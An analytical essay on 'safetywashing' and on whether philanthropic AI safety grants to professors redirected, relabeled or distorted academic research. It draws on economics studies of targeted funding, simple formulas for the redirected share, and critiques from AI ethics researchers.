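Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safetywashing" for misleading claims about safety in a LessWrong post of that name. He based it on greenwashing, in which companies present themselves as kinder to the environment than they are. His opening example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions advertising it, according to a book that Scholl suspected of bias against the company. He expected that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to present their projects as helping with it. His example from AI was a new company that planned to train models to operate every piece of software with a programming interface and called this the safest path to general intelligence.

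The word may be older than the post. A commenter who had worked on AI ethics in 2018 remembered hearing it often then, mostly on Twitter. Scholl replied that he had searched LessWrong and Google before writing and hadn't found much. His post gives the earliest clear definition among these accounts. A regular LessWrong contributor later wrote that he had used the term at least every week or two over the following year. Hendrycks and others have since used it in a statistical sense, to describe safety benchmarks that mostly track general capability.

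Scholl and later writers were writing mainly about companies. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, lists tactics such as favoring whichever idea of safety is convenient and confusing safety with other qualities people want in an AI system. Critics of academic grants are describing the second tactic when they complain about fairness research labeled as safety. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a developer who wants a system to be harmless in future should learn to make it unbiased and civil now. The commenter also noted that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. None of the fifteen main faculty grants has fairness as its stated subject.

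In a comment under Scholl's post, Hendrycks offered a practical response to how easily researchers can describe their work as safety-relevant. He and his colleagues had begun attaching "X-Risk Sheets" to their papers. On these questionnaires, researchers explain how their work reduces existential risk and give evidence that it does more than advance capabilities. Another commenter compared the sheets to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, having already decided what to do. This commenter had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting AI and had concluded that it did little for alignment, but now found a similar project justified on one of Hendrycks's own sheets. The commenter thought researchers could claim that almost any AI paper helps if they argued at that level of abstraction. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that a written claim at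 least gives critics something specific to attack, whereas a professor talking to a funder can adjust the story to the listener. He would have required the sheets only from researchers who said their papers were about safety or who wanted safety funding.

People can also fool themselves about whether their work helps with safety. One commenter, who had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy at the European Parliament, came to think he had been choosing whatever looked like a contribution to safety. He believed most people he had spoken to in the field were making similar mistakes. This is again one person's impression, but these people had joined because they cared, so a funder can't rule out relabeling by hiring only committed people.

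### A label that academics did adopt

The best-documented change of label in this area concerns mechanistic interpretability, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its history. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of the internals of neural networks by 2016. Their workshop on the subject, first held in 2018, quickly became one of the most popular at NLP conferences. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image models, and used the term publicly in 2020 to distinguish his approach from methods that highlight the pixels a model relies on. From 2021 the researchers around him turned to language models, with goals and methods that largely continued those of the NLP researchers. The newcomers often came from outside NLP, drawn by arguments about existential risk, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums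 or in private groups.

The older group then began to use the newcomers' term, "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe explained why: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." A footnote in their paper mentions millions of dollars in grants from charities tied to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy. By then, the term often indicated who had written a paper more than what methods they had used. For example, one popular guide counted a technique as mechanistic but not the paper it credited for that technique.

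This shows that academics will adopt a label when students and money come with it, and can do so without changing their methods much. But it is an account of one research community by two of its members, written partly as a joke, and it does not follow any lab before and after a grant. The label was also "mechanistic", which is narrower than "safety". The case is also awkward for critics of relabeling, because if the older group was already doing the kind of research that safety funders wanted, the new label helped those funders find it.

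*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the boundaries of a discipline affect which researchers count as its experts and join public discussions of it, especially when funding bodies adopt those boundaries. A participant in an older LessWrong discussion described two ways to make AI safety prestigious. One is to make serious work on the problem prestigious. The other, often easier, is to widen the definition to include something that is already prestigious, such as fixing problems with self-driving cars. A professor who counts as a safety expert only because the definition was widened may end up advising governments on risks she has never studied.

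### Three charges against the funded work

Critics who complain of relabeling may mean that the work is useless, that it is useful but would have happened anyway, or that it speeds up capabilities. A little algebra keeps these apart. Let *r* be the redirected share of a grant, *s* the value for safety of a dollar of the funded research, and *f* the value for safety of a dollar of whatever the lab does with money that the grant frees. Leaving aside effects on careers and reputations, each dollar of the grant then adds

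(*r* × *s*) + ((1 − *r*) × *f*).

If the redirected share is 40%, for example, a $1 million grant adds $400,000 of safety research and $600,000 of something else. *s* is about zero if the work is useless, and *r* is about zero if the work would have happened anyway. If the grant speeds up dangerous capabilities, *s* or *f* may be negative.

Yudkowsky claims that the work is useless, which could be true even if no one relabeled anything. If he is right, a professor who drops her old research program and faithfully pursues the new one wastes the whole grant. Relabeling might be the better outcome if her old subject had some value.

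One reply is that a researcher's motive and label don't determine what her paper is worth. A defense against adversarial attacks works equally well whether she built it to prevent a catastrophe or to get tenure. One LessWrong contributor admitted that he started working on alignment to get attention on the site. Scholl made a similar concession about greenwashing, saying that hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed probably help the environment a little, even when the hotel mainly wants to save on utilities. Motive matters more for later work, because a professor who wants only the grant has less reason to keep working on the problem when it becomes harder to publish. The reply also doesn't show whether robustness research helps against catastrophic risk, which depends on the research itself.

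The relabeling argument does support the charge that the work is useful but would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy took this charge seriously enough to raise it in April 2017. But a lab's earlier papers cannot prove what it would have done without the grant. A professor with a longstanding interest in reliability may have had no money for a second student to work on it. And some projects, such as Levine and Dragan's plan to interrupt robots mid-task, look new.

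The charge also applies to people other than professors, since Open Philanthropy had the same doubt about the effective altruists funded in 2015. A funder that pays only people who already care about catastrophic risk avoids insincere proposals, but it may still pay for work they would have found some way to do. Evidence on how far scientists change subjects when money becomes available would help to settle the matter, and economists have studied this in other fields.

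**The work speeds up capabilities.** This charge partly conflicts with the previous one. If a lab would have done the funded research anyway, the grant is responsible for what the lab buys with the freed money, not for any harm the research does. In the earlier example of the professor with ten students, the foundation may in effect have paid for image generation, and it might not notice even if it read every reliability paper it receives.

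Critics also worry that the funded research could do harm by advancing capabilities. The contributor who imagined $100 billion a year was unsure whether so much undirected money would do net good leaving aside its effect on capabilities, and fairly confident that it would do harm once that effect was included. Open Philanthropy's critic argued that systems with shallow alignment are more useful, and that building them before anyone knows how to align more powerful systems brings the danger closer. Professors and students need to publish, but Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some people in the alignment community have argued against publishing interpretability research at all, for fear that it would advance dangerous capabilities.

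The robustness grants were unlikely to speed up AI, for the reason already given. That charge applies more strongly to Abbeel and Tamar's work on generative models, and to any method that makes a model follow instructions better, because companies can sell a model that follows instructions.

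## The objection that the money distorts academic research

Other critics have the opposite fear, that professors do change their research to suit the donor. They argue that a few wealthy donors worried about future catastrophes have drawn academics away from studying harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination in hiring and intrusive surveillance. Many of these critics work in AI ethics, the study of how automated systems treat people and who should be held responsible for the results.

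### Gebru's criticism

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020. According to Time, she lost the job after refusing to take her name off a paper about the biases of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

In an essay for Wired, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, Gebru (2022) criticized effective altruism's influence on the AI research agenda, which she linked to a race to develop harmful systems. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) cite the essay for what they call the distraction argument. According to this argument, talent, funding and attention are limited, so whatever goes to preventing unlikely but enormous disasters is unavailable for addressing the harms people suffer today.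 Those harms fall disproportionately on marginalized groups, who have to wait for fair treatment until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

The complaint about a race applies mainly to companies. Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traced much of the drive to build AGI to ideas with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and argued that talk of "safety" helps the movement behind that drive evade accountability. They urged researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Many of the faculty grants fit that advice fairly well, since they fund defined tasks such as checking whether an image classifier withstands attacks or getting a robot to deliver a container of liquid. Gebru and Torres might still object to the donor's reasons for paying.

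The distraction argument applies more directly to the grants, because a professor has limited time. But a critic would have to show both that she changed her research and that the work she gave up dealt with present harms. If she gave up a project on image compression, for example, the grant would not have reduced research on discrimination.

### The Ahmed study

Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied the community that supplies much of this money. In a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said they chose the subject in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was setting up his own philanthropy. His FTX Future Fund gave grants to effective altruist causes until his exchange went bankrupt.

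In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) used ethnography, the close observation of a group's habits, to study how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself. They called it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions as ways of developing the community's ideas and passing them on.

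The article opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings she reads safety papers from the community's forums, and she notices how much the community is influencing companies, universities and governments. Ahmed and colleagues wrote that this is roughly a real path. They listed career programs among the community's methods for spreading its ideas, and noted that academic research groups had begun to attract sizable donations. In their account, many of the Future Fund's grants strengthened the community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI.

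They concluded that the community's influence had persisted despite public criticism, and that nobody can properly evaluate its claims about AI without understanding the moral convictions behind them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a later proposal for research standards, draws on the study to describe a risk of monoculture, in which close-knit researchers rely on trust and reputation and stop testing their shared assumptions.

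This is evidence about how a community recruits people and spreads its ideas. It is much weaker evidence that grants changed what professors study, because forums and prize competitions are very different from the daily work of a university lab. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so they could not show what that field had lost.

Ahmed came closer to the question in her interview with Hendrix. She said that some computer science professors had used Future Fund money for a course buyout, which releases a professor from teaching for a semester. By her account, they thought of it as "just a grant that I got from somewhere" and didn't look into the ideological project behind it. A free semester could change what a professor works on, but someone who hasn't noticed the donor's ideology has little reason to bend her research to fit it. The story therefore supports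 the charge of relabeling at least as well as the charge of distortion. Ahmed did not say how many professors had done this, and the money did not come from Open Philanthropy.

Her complaint about disclosure is harder to dismiss. There are rules about disclosing tobacco companies' funding of research, but Ahmed said she and her colleagues had found people on the community's forums suggesting that projects not mention their ties to effective altruism. Hendrycks did something similar but milder when he left existential risk implicit in a paper for academics, although he explained that decision openly in a newsletter. Open Philanthropy published the size and purpose of its faculty grants, but a student joining a funded lab might never have read that information.

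Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that contained the study, told Hendrix that the study showed "a very deliberate effort to change the course of science". Open Philanthropy could hardly deny the intention, since one of its stated aims was to establish AI safety as a field. Metcalf objects to the same field-building that supporters praise, and they disagree about whether the new subject is worth more than whatever it replaces. He also said that most work in AI is already practical and grounded, though it lacks the money and coherence of the movement he was criticizing. If he is right, the donors have not yet changed the course of AI research as a whole.

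### What the counts show

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further, claiming that the culture in Ahmed's study drives much of today's research and policymaking. Conference papers don't support the part about research. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to identify those about safety or ethics. They found 2,874 on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. Together these make up about 6% of the total, even though three of the twelve conferences specialize in such subjects. A professor who moves into safety is therefore more likely to come from another part of machine learning than from ethics.

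The count is rough because it leaves out preprints and its safety category covers ordinary robustness as well as existential risk. Roytburg and Miller did find that the two camps mostly work separately, with 83% of co-authorship links joining people in the same category. But this separation doesn't show that one camp grew at the other's expense, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had published work that touched on both subjects.

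In *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) made a version of this objection about robot rights, the question of whether machines might one day deserve moral or legal protection. They argued that interest in such questions influences research agendas and funding while work on harms to people remains comparatively underfunded. But by their own count, research on reducing bias had more grants than research on the moral status of machines. The bias research had 3,808 distinct grants and 8,769 publications, or about 0.43 grants per publication, compared with 1,384 grants and 9,694 publications, or about 0.14, for research on moral status. Government and other policy documents also drew on the bias research far more often.

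Karthikeyan and Boudourides still saw a blind spot, because scholars published roughly as much on robot rights as on bias, even though the documented harms came from bias. They said their data do not show one subject displacing the other. Robot rights are also a poor stand-in for catastrophic risk, which has different donors and researchers.

A complaint about research methods applies better to technical grants. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that past funding went mainly to technical work on alignment, and that safety fellowships reflect the field's "methodological insularity". The paper's examples of funding are grant programs from OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. Research with human participants costs more than running tests on a model, so a funder that ignores the difference will tend to get tests on models. If the argument is right, a donor with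 no interest in speculative risks could still narrow a field just by paying for what computer scientists already know how to do.

### The size and terms of the grants

Defenders of the grants can point out that they were small. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts US federal funding for non-defense academic research on AI at $1.5 billion, and reports that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. The main faculty grants totaled about $13.3 million, less than 1% of either amount.

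Companies may also be a more likely cause of the change that critics describe. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that researchers neglect addiction and the loss of human skills. It blames industry for capturing academic research with its money, computers and salaries, but acknowledges that its list of causes relies heavily on its writers' own perception. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, corporate research tends to concentrate on alignment and pre-release testing, and gives less attention to problems such as bias once a system is in use. A professor who moved from studying bias to studying alignment might have been following the interests of the companies that hire her students.

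Small grants can still influence a field with few researchers. Adversarial robustness was already crowded, so the grants for it probably changed its direction very little. Few academics worked on alignment in 2017, so a single donor could have much more influence over which questions students in that field learned to ask. The damage to universities was limited because much of the donors' money went elsewhere, as Transformer's account of safety researchers building their own institutions suggests.

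Another defense is that professors with open-agenda grants, such as Liang and Bengio, kept control of their research. The donor still chose whom to fund and whether to renew, and a professor who hopes for another grant can guess what the donor would like to see. Even so, an open agenda does protect against distortion, though it also makes relabeling easy. A contract that names the exact question would make relabeling harder but give the donor more power over the research, so no contract will satisfy both groups of critics.

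Some of the funded work could also help with present harms. A lender's model that estimates its own uncertainty can refer an application to a person when that uncertainty is high. Steinhardt's grant covered ways to combine many people's preferences, which bears on whose values a system serves, a question ethics researchers often ask. Roytburg and Miller suggest that tools from interpretability research could help people audit algorithms for bias. *What Is AI Safety?* examines a simple definition under which any project that aims to reduce harms from AI belongs to AI safety. Under that definition, discrimination research would already be part of the field, whether or not it lowers catastrophic risk.

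But work with more than one use can also make present harms worse. For example, making a face-recognition system more robust to bad lighting and deliberate disguise also makes it better at surveillance. This helps whoever operates the system, but the people it watches may prefer that it fail.

### Whether both charges can be true

A grant can distort only the research that it changes. If the redirected share is 10%, then at most 10% of the funded work can have come at the expense of something else. A high redirected share makes distortion possible without proving it, because a professor may hire extra students and leave her other projects alone. Let *G* be the size of the grant, *r* the redirected share, and *q* the fraction of redirected work that replaces research on present harms. The amount of such research lost is then

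*G* × *r* × *q*.

Suppose a donor gives $1 million each to two professors, Ana and Ben. Ana has studied reliability for years and moves most of her existing students onto the grant, so her redirected share is 10%. Ben used to divide his time between speech recognition and discrimination in hiring. His redirected share is 90%, and a third of the new work replaces his research on discrimination. Ben's grant therefore displaces $300,000 worth of research on discrimination, while Ana's could displace at most $100,000 worth of research on present harms, even if all her new work replaced such research.

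A critic who visited only Ana's lab would correctly report relabeling there, and one who visited only Ben's would correctly report distortion. Across the two grants the redirected share is 50%, so neither critic could conclude that nearly all of the donor's money had the effect they saw. Ana might even use the government money that the grant freed to study discrimination, in which case her relabeling would have helped the subject that Ben abandoned.

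Professors probably differ in whether they relabel existing work or change what they study. A professor with a long record in reliability and government funding with few restrictions can easily relabel, while a new professor with no other money may have to do what the grant describes. One project can also include both relabeled and new work, as Levine and Dragan's mix of continuing robotics research and new experiments suggests.

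Relabeling can also shift public attention without changing any research. If Ana now appears on conference panels and government committees as a safety expert, she may take a seat that would have gone to someone who studies discrimination. Much of Ahmed's worry is about this kind of influence, so evidence that labs are relabeling existing work would not fully answer her.

The money may also affect people who never received a grant. Some of the teams that the Future of Life Institute turned down in 2015 may have changed their plans in the hope of winning, and a study of funded labs would miss those changes.

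Economists have measured how much scientists in other fields shift their research toward topics with targeted funding, but these critics also need to know what work the scientists give up to do so. One test would count the papers on discrimination and surveillance that the funded professors published before and after their grants, and compare the change with that for similar professors without grants. If the funded professors had published almost nothing on those subjects beforehand, their grants could have displaced very little such work.

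## Whether grants change what professors study

Critics who say professors relabeled existing work and critics who say the grants distorted research make opposite assumptions about how much of the money paid for work the labs would not otherwise have done. Supporters can accept a small share if the money mainly trained students or made the subject respectable. But defending the grants for the research they produced requires showing that the labs did something new with the money.

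### What a redirected dollar buys

Let *G* be the money spent and *r* the redirected share. Let *v* be the safety value of a dollar of redirected research, compared with a dollar in the best other use the funder could find. The safety work gained is then

*G* × *r* × *v*.

The formula leaves out effects on careers and reputations, and it counts whatever the lab does with freed money as worthless for safety.

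Liang's 2017 grant came to about $334,000 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that *v* is 1, so a redirected dollar in his lab did as much good as a dollar in the best alternative. A year of the grant then bought about $33,000 of safety work if the redirected share was 10%, and about $200,000 if it was 60%. The difference in redirected share alone changes the estimate by a factor of six.

Counting only the research, the grant matches the best alternative only if *r* × *v* equals 1, where *r* is the share of the grant that is redirected and *v* is the value of a redirected dollar relative to a dollar in the alternative. If 60% is redirected, *v* would have to be about 1.7, which is possible if the professor is very good. If 10% is redirected, *v* would have to be 10, which is hard to believe. Estimates of *v* also have to account for the alternative's own redirected share. Funding a safety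 nonprofit, for example, achieves little if it would have found the money elsewhere.

### The price of a new subject

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) comes closest to putting a price on changing a scientist's topic. It uses data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls, which set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children.

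Myers studied whether winners of these calls did research they would not have done otherwise. Simply comparing winners with losers would mislead, because the two groups usually differ in ability. Myers instead compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but had different chances of funding. Such differences can arise at the NIH because reviewers judge proposals by scientific field, while the money comes from institutes organized mainly by disease, some of which have more to spend in a given year. This comparison let him separate the effect of the money from the quality of the scientist. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019), a summary for a general audience, reports that winners published more than losers and that their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

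Myers estimated the price of getting scientists to change topics from their decisions about whether to apply for grants. For each call, he knew how much money was on offer and how closely each scientist's earlier work resembled the topic. If scientists pass up large grants on unfamiliar topics but apply for small ones on familiar topics, their choices show how much they dislike changing direction. He put the price of moving a scientist to a project 30% different from their earlier work at roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. This estimate depends on his model of how scientists weigh money against familiarity. An earlier draft, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), expressed the result as a small change of direction requiring four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

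Familiarity with the topic affected researchers' decisions to apply far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. A targeted call mostly attracts people who already work on similar topics, so it probably redirects little of their research.

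The calls may still have been good value. Myers found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. This finding is about who applies, and doesn't show that changing topic made anyone more productive. It gives some support to paying established faculty, since a funder may benefit from supporting very able people who change their research only a little.

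Moving people further may also make their work worse. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that targeted funding could lead to less influential research when it draws researchers away from familiar areas. If so, *v* tends to fall as *r* rises. A specialist in adversarial attacks will do good work on adversarial attacks, but she would have done much of it anyway. Paying her to study whether language models deceive their users would redirect more of her time, but she would be a beginner. A funder that looked only for the highest redirected share would therefore end up paying for work that researchers do badly.

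### Applying, winning and going back

A Swedish study, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023), reaches a more skeptical conclusion about the effect of grants. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued 21 calls between 2011 and 2018, on subjects that included software-intensive systems, and funded 152 of the 1,234 applications it received. Mancuso and Broström measured how closely the titles and abstracts of each scientist's papers matched the text of the call, from five years before the call to five years after. They compared winners with unsuccessful applicants, and applicants with similar scientists who could have applied but did not.

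Applicants moved toward the topic of the call more than scientists who had not applied. But the published version, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026), reports that winners moved no faster than losers. In the working paper, the two economists suggested that writing a proposal gives people ideas and contacts, which they pursue with other money if they lose. If so, the foundation changed science more by announcing the call than by awarding grants. Another possibility is that people apply when they are already moving toward a subject. Mancuso and Broström said they had not definitively separated the two explanations.

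If writing a proposal changes what professors study, an open competition like the Future of Life Institute's can affect the research of even the teams it rejects. Liang's 2017 grant came out of an inquiry into his group, and that kind of grant gives few other labs a reason to write a proposal.

Myers found that winning a grant affected what researchers studied, but the Swedish study did not find this effect. His comparison is the better test of the money's effect, because budgets helped decide which of two similar applicants won. The Swedish panels picked winners on merit, and matching can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded. However, some of the Swedish calls were in computing, which is closer to machine learning than brain tumor research is.

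When a grant changes a professor's subject, the change may not last. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) studied 10,475 recipients of British grants in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched scientists whose funder had set the aims with similar scientists who had proposed their own, and used citation patterns to sort their papers into topics. Scientists with funder-set aims changed their interests more, but both groups tended to drift back toward their old interests when the funding ended.

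Open-agenda grants resemble the grants in this comparison whose recipients moved less, which suggests they may do less to change what professors study. A survey of American professors points the same way. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a national sample what they would do with a hypothetical windfall for any research they liked, and randomly varied its size and length. Professors offered larger sums were more likely to say they would expand existing projects, while those offered smaller sums were more likely to choose work less related to what they were doing. But changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15% to 30% changed the chance of picking a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design has more effect on who seeks it than on what the winner does.

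The median grant at the universities Myers and Tham surveyed was $300,000 over three years. Liang's was more than four times that, over four years. If professors do what they said they would in the survey, a grant like his mostly makes the existing lab bigger. However, people are not always good at predicting what they would do with a windfall.

Some evidence favors giving scientists freedom. Myers and Tham describe an older study by Azoulay and colleagues that compared leading biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with those funded by the NIH. The institute's grants were larger and longer and had fewer constraints. Its scientists were more likely to change direction, and they produced more highly influential papers and more flops. But they could change to any subject they liked, whereas Open Philanthropy needed professors to move toward research on catastrophic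 risk.

### Adapting and renaming

Publication records can show that a scientist changed topics, but not why. Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities as their budgets shrank. The physicists had developed strategies for choosing outside funders and adapting their research. These adaptations affected the content of the research, including its quality and how innovative it was. The strategies differed between the two countries and between top scientists and the rest, so an average from any of these studies may not apply to someone like Bengio.

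Professors can respond to a funder in ways other than changing what they study. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, describes four kinds of response. Scientists can try to change the funding environment, change how they seek money, change how they use it, or adapt the research itself. For example, rewriting proposals changes how a professor seeks money, and moving students between grants changes how she uses it. Laudel argues that all four affect the research in some way, but only the last begins with a decision to study something else.

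Nanotechnology is the usual example of scientists renaming old work to attract new money. *Nano a gigantic label* (2003), a news article, quotes Eric Drexler, who popularized the term in the 1980s, complaining that "work that scientists have been doing for decades is now being relabeled nanotechnology." Congress had recently earmarked $2.4 billion for the subject. Drexler had founded a nanotechnology think tank and cared a great deal about what counted as nanotechnology. He did not say how many projects had been relabeled.

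*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) has better data, drawn from 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026, though it concerns words that scholars had reason to avoid. In early 2025, US agencies began screening research for terms such as "diversity," "equity" and "climate crisis." The study used a language model to classify whether each flagged word appeared in connection with gender, race or the environment. After the screening began, the share of papers using the words this way fell by 2.5 percentage points at universities that relied heavily on federal money, relative to other American universities.

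Rohner and colleagues then asked whether economists had changed their subjects or only their vocabulary. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment. The rest came from papers in which these were side issues, where an author might have dropped a minor analysis or reworded a paragraph. The test still relies on the flagged words, so an economist who kept her subject but avoided every listed term would look the same as one who had abandoned it.

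Counting papers that mention "AI safety" before and after a grant could overstate the grant's effect, because a lab that only added the phrase to its abstracts would appear to have changed its research. Similarly, a count of papers using the word "mechanistic" would have suggested that the language-processing researchers who adopted it had changed topics, though many had been studying the internal workings of models for years.

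### How far this applies to machine learning

Most of this evidence comes from fields where changing topics is expensive. A biologist who switches to a different disease may need new animals, equipment and staff with different training. A machine learning group can often start on a new problem with its existing computers and published code. Myers's estimate of $4 million is therefore probably much too high for a machine learning lab. If it were right, none of the main faculty grants would have been large enough to produce a 30% change, since the largest was $2.4 million and was shared by three professors.

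Machine learning researchers also change topics often without being paid to. This makes it easier for a funder to attract them, but also easier to lose them to the next popular topic. Comparing a single lab's work before and after a grant can easily mislead, because the lab might have changed topics anyway.

Professors who turned down high pay in industry probably won't change subjects for research money that they mostly can't spend on themselves. Their students can pick another project or leave for a company if they find the funder's topic dull, so a professor's promise to work on a subject doesn't guarantee that her lab will.

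Students are the best reason to expect grants to redirect a larger share of research than studies of established scientists suggest. A new doctoral student has no existing research subject to leave. If a grant lets a lab admit a student who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and she starts on a safety problem, the lab's research changes even if the professor's interests don't. Open Philanthropy's grants mostly paid for students, whereas the Swedish study followed only the lead applicants. How much these grants redirect research therefore depends largely on who chooses the students' projects.

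The share of work that would not have happened without the grant might be nearer 10% than 60% in a lab with a long record in robustness, and well above 60% in a young lab with few other funders. These are guesses. The formula needs this share, but the studies measure how similar papers are, so none of their numbers can be used in it directly.

### Federal cuts and the value of private money

The fifteen main faculty grants date from before 2025, when professors could usually count on the US government to pay out the grants it had awarded. They can count on that less now. By January 2026 the government had canceled or suspended 1,996 grants from the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university research, according to figures that Rohner and colleagues cite. The count includes grants outside machine learning, and it does not show how many labs found other money.

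In the earlier example, a professor moved her three reliability students from a government grant to a foundation grant, and the redirected share was zero. If the government had instead cancelled its grant and she had no other way to pay the students, the foundation's money would have kept their projects going. The redirected share would then be 100%, because the work would otherwise have stopped, even though the lab's list of papers would look the same as before.

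A funder that insists on new topics would turn this lab down, which could be a mistake. But the share stays high only while the lab has no other source of money. If the university would have covered the students for a year, or a court would have restored the grant, the foundation's money has added less research than the foundation thinks. A lab about to lose its students also has a strong incentive to describe its work in whatever terms a private donor likes. The cuts raise the share for labs that do relevant work and can't otherwise fund it, but they also bring in more applicants whose work isn't relevant.

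Federal pressure could also change which topics professors feel safe studying. Research on fairness in AI often uses words such as "equity" and "diversity", so a professor might move from it to robustness because that attracts less political attention. If she held a private safety grant, critics could blame the donor for a move that the government had caused. Private money may not protect her from that pressure. Rohner and colleagues found that the decline among economists was not confined to papers that acknowledged federal funding, which they took as a sign of self-censorship. Their evidence is stronger for whole teams than for individuals, because the effect was smaller and not statistically significant when they classified economists only by their own university.

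### How to measure the redirected share

None of these studies followed Open Philanthropy's grantees, but the same methods would work on them. A researcher would collect each professor's papers from about five years before the award to five years after it ended, and do the same for professors who did not get an award but had similar seniority, output, earlier topics and other funding. Readers who did not know who funded each paper would then judge its topic, without relying on whether it used the word "safety".

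Call the yearly rise in safety-relevant papers *F* at the funded labs and *C* at the comparison labs, and let *P* be the number of such papers per year that the grant paid for. A rough estimate of the redirected share is

(*F* − *C*) ÷ *P*.

Suppose a funded lab goes from four relevant papers a year to ten, while similar labs go from four to eight. The funded lab's acknowledgments credit the grant with five of its ten papers. The comparison with similar labs suggests that the grant produced only two of those five, a redirected share of 40%. Papers differ in size and value, so a careful study would also count the time students spent on each project.

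The comparison labs show how much the subject would have grown anyway. Brady, Traag and colleagues use the same idea on a much larger scale in *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*. They compare topic changes under 100 targeted funding programs with ordinary changes under 70 untargeted ones. Their initial results suggest that what scientists publish lines up closely with targeted funding, but this could be because funders chose people who were already working on the topic.

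Selection bias would also be a serious problem here, because Open Philanthropy looked for professors who were interested in safety, and they might have moved toward it without a grant. The best comparison group would be professors whom the funder seriously considered but turned down for reasons unrelated to their plans, such as a limited budget, and probably only the funder knows who they are. The main grants went to only 18 named researchers, so a study could detect a large change in their work but would probably miss a modest one.

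Estimates of a grant's effect can also be wrong if the grant influenced the comparison labs. If Bengio's involvement persuaded other deep learning researchers to take up safety, the comparison labs would do more safety research too, and the estimate would be too low because it left out this influence. Canceled government grants cause a different error, since a lab that would have shrunk without a private grant may look unchanged. A study that covers 2025 or later would need to record what other funding each lab lost.

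A funder could collect better evidence for very little money. Before deciding, it could ask each professor which students would work on which projects without the grant, and later check what happened in the labs it turned down.

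## How far ordinary reliability research helps against catastrophic risk

A low redirected share matters less to a funder if the lab's ordinary research also helps against catastrophic risk. If the redirected share is 40% and the professor spends the freed money on reliability projects that don't reduce catastrophic risk, each grant dollar buys 40 cents' worth of safety research. If those projects are half as useful as the research the funder wanted, each dollar buys 70 cents' worth. How useful they are depends on whether methods that make current systems dependable will also work on far more capable ones.

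### Leech's model

Effective altruists used to recommend AI safety partly because so few people worked on it. In 2017 the career-advice group 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide did. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech argued that such counts missed academics whose research helps even though they never call it safety.

He started from a rough estimate that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. To find the share of their work that was relevant, SR, he used four fractions:

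- C is the share of academic AI work that goes to capabilities.
- S is the share that goes to short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
- CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety.
- SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety, which for Leech meant keeping AGI under control.

The relevant share is then

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

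The first term is capabilities work that happens to help with safety both now and later. The second is short-term safety work that helps later. Since SL appears in both, the formula simplifies to

SR = SL × (C × CS + S).

Doubling SL doubles the answer, and if SL is zero the size of academia makes no difference.

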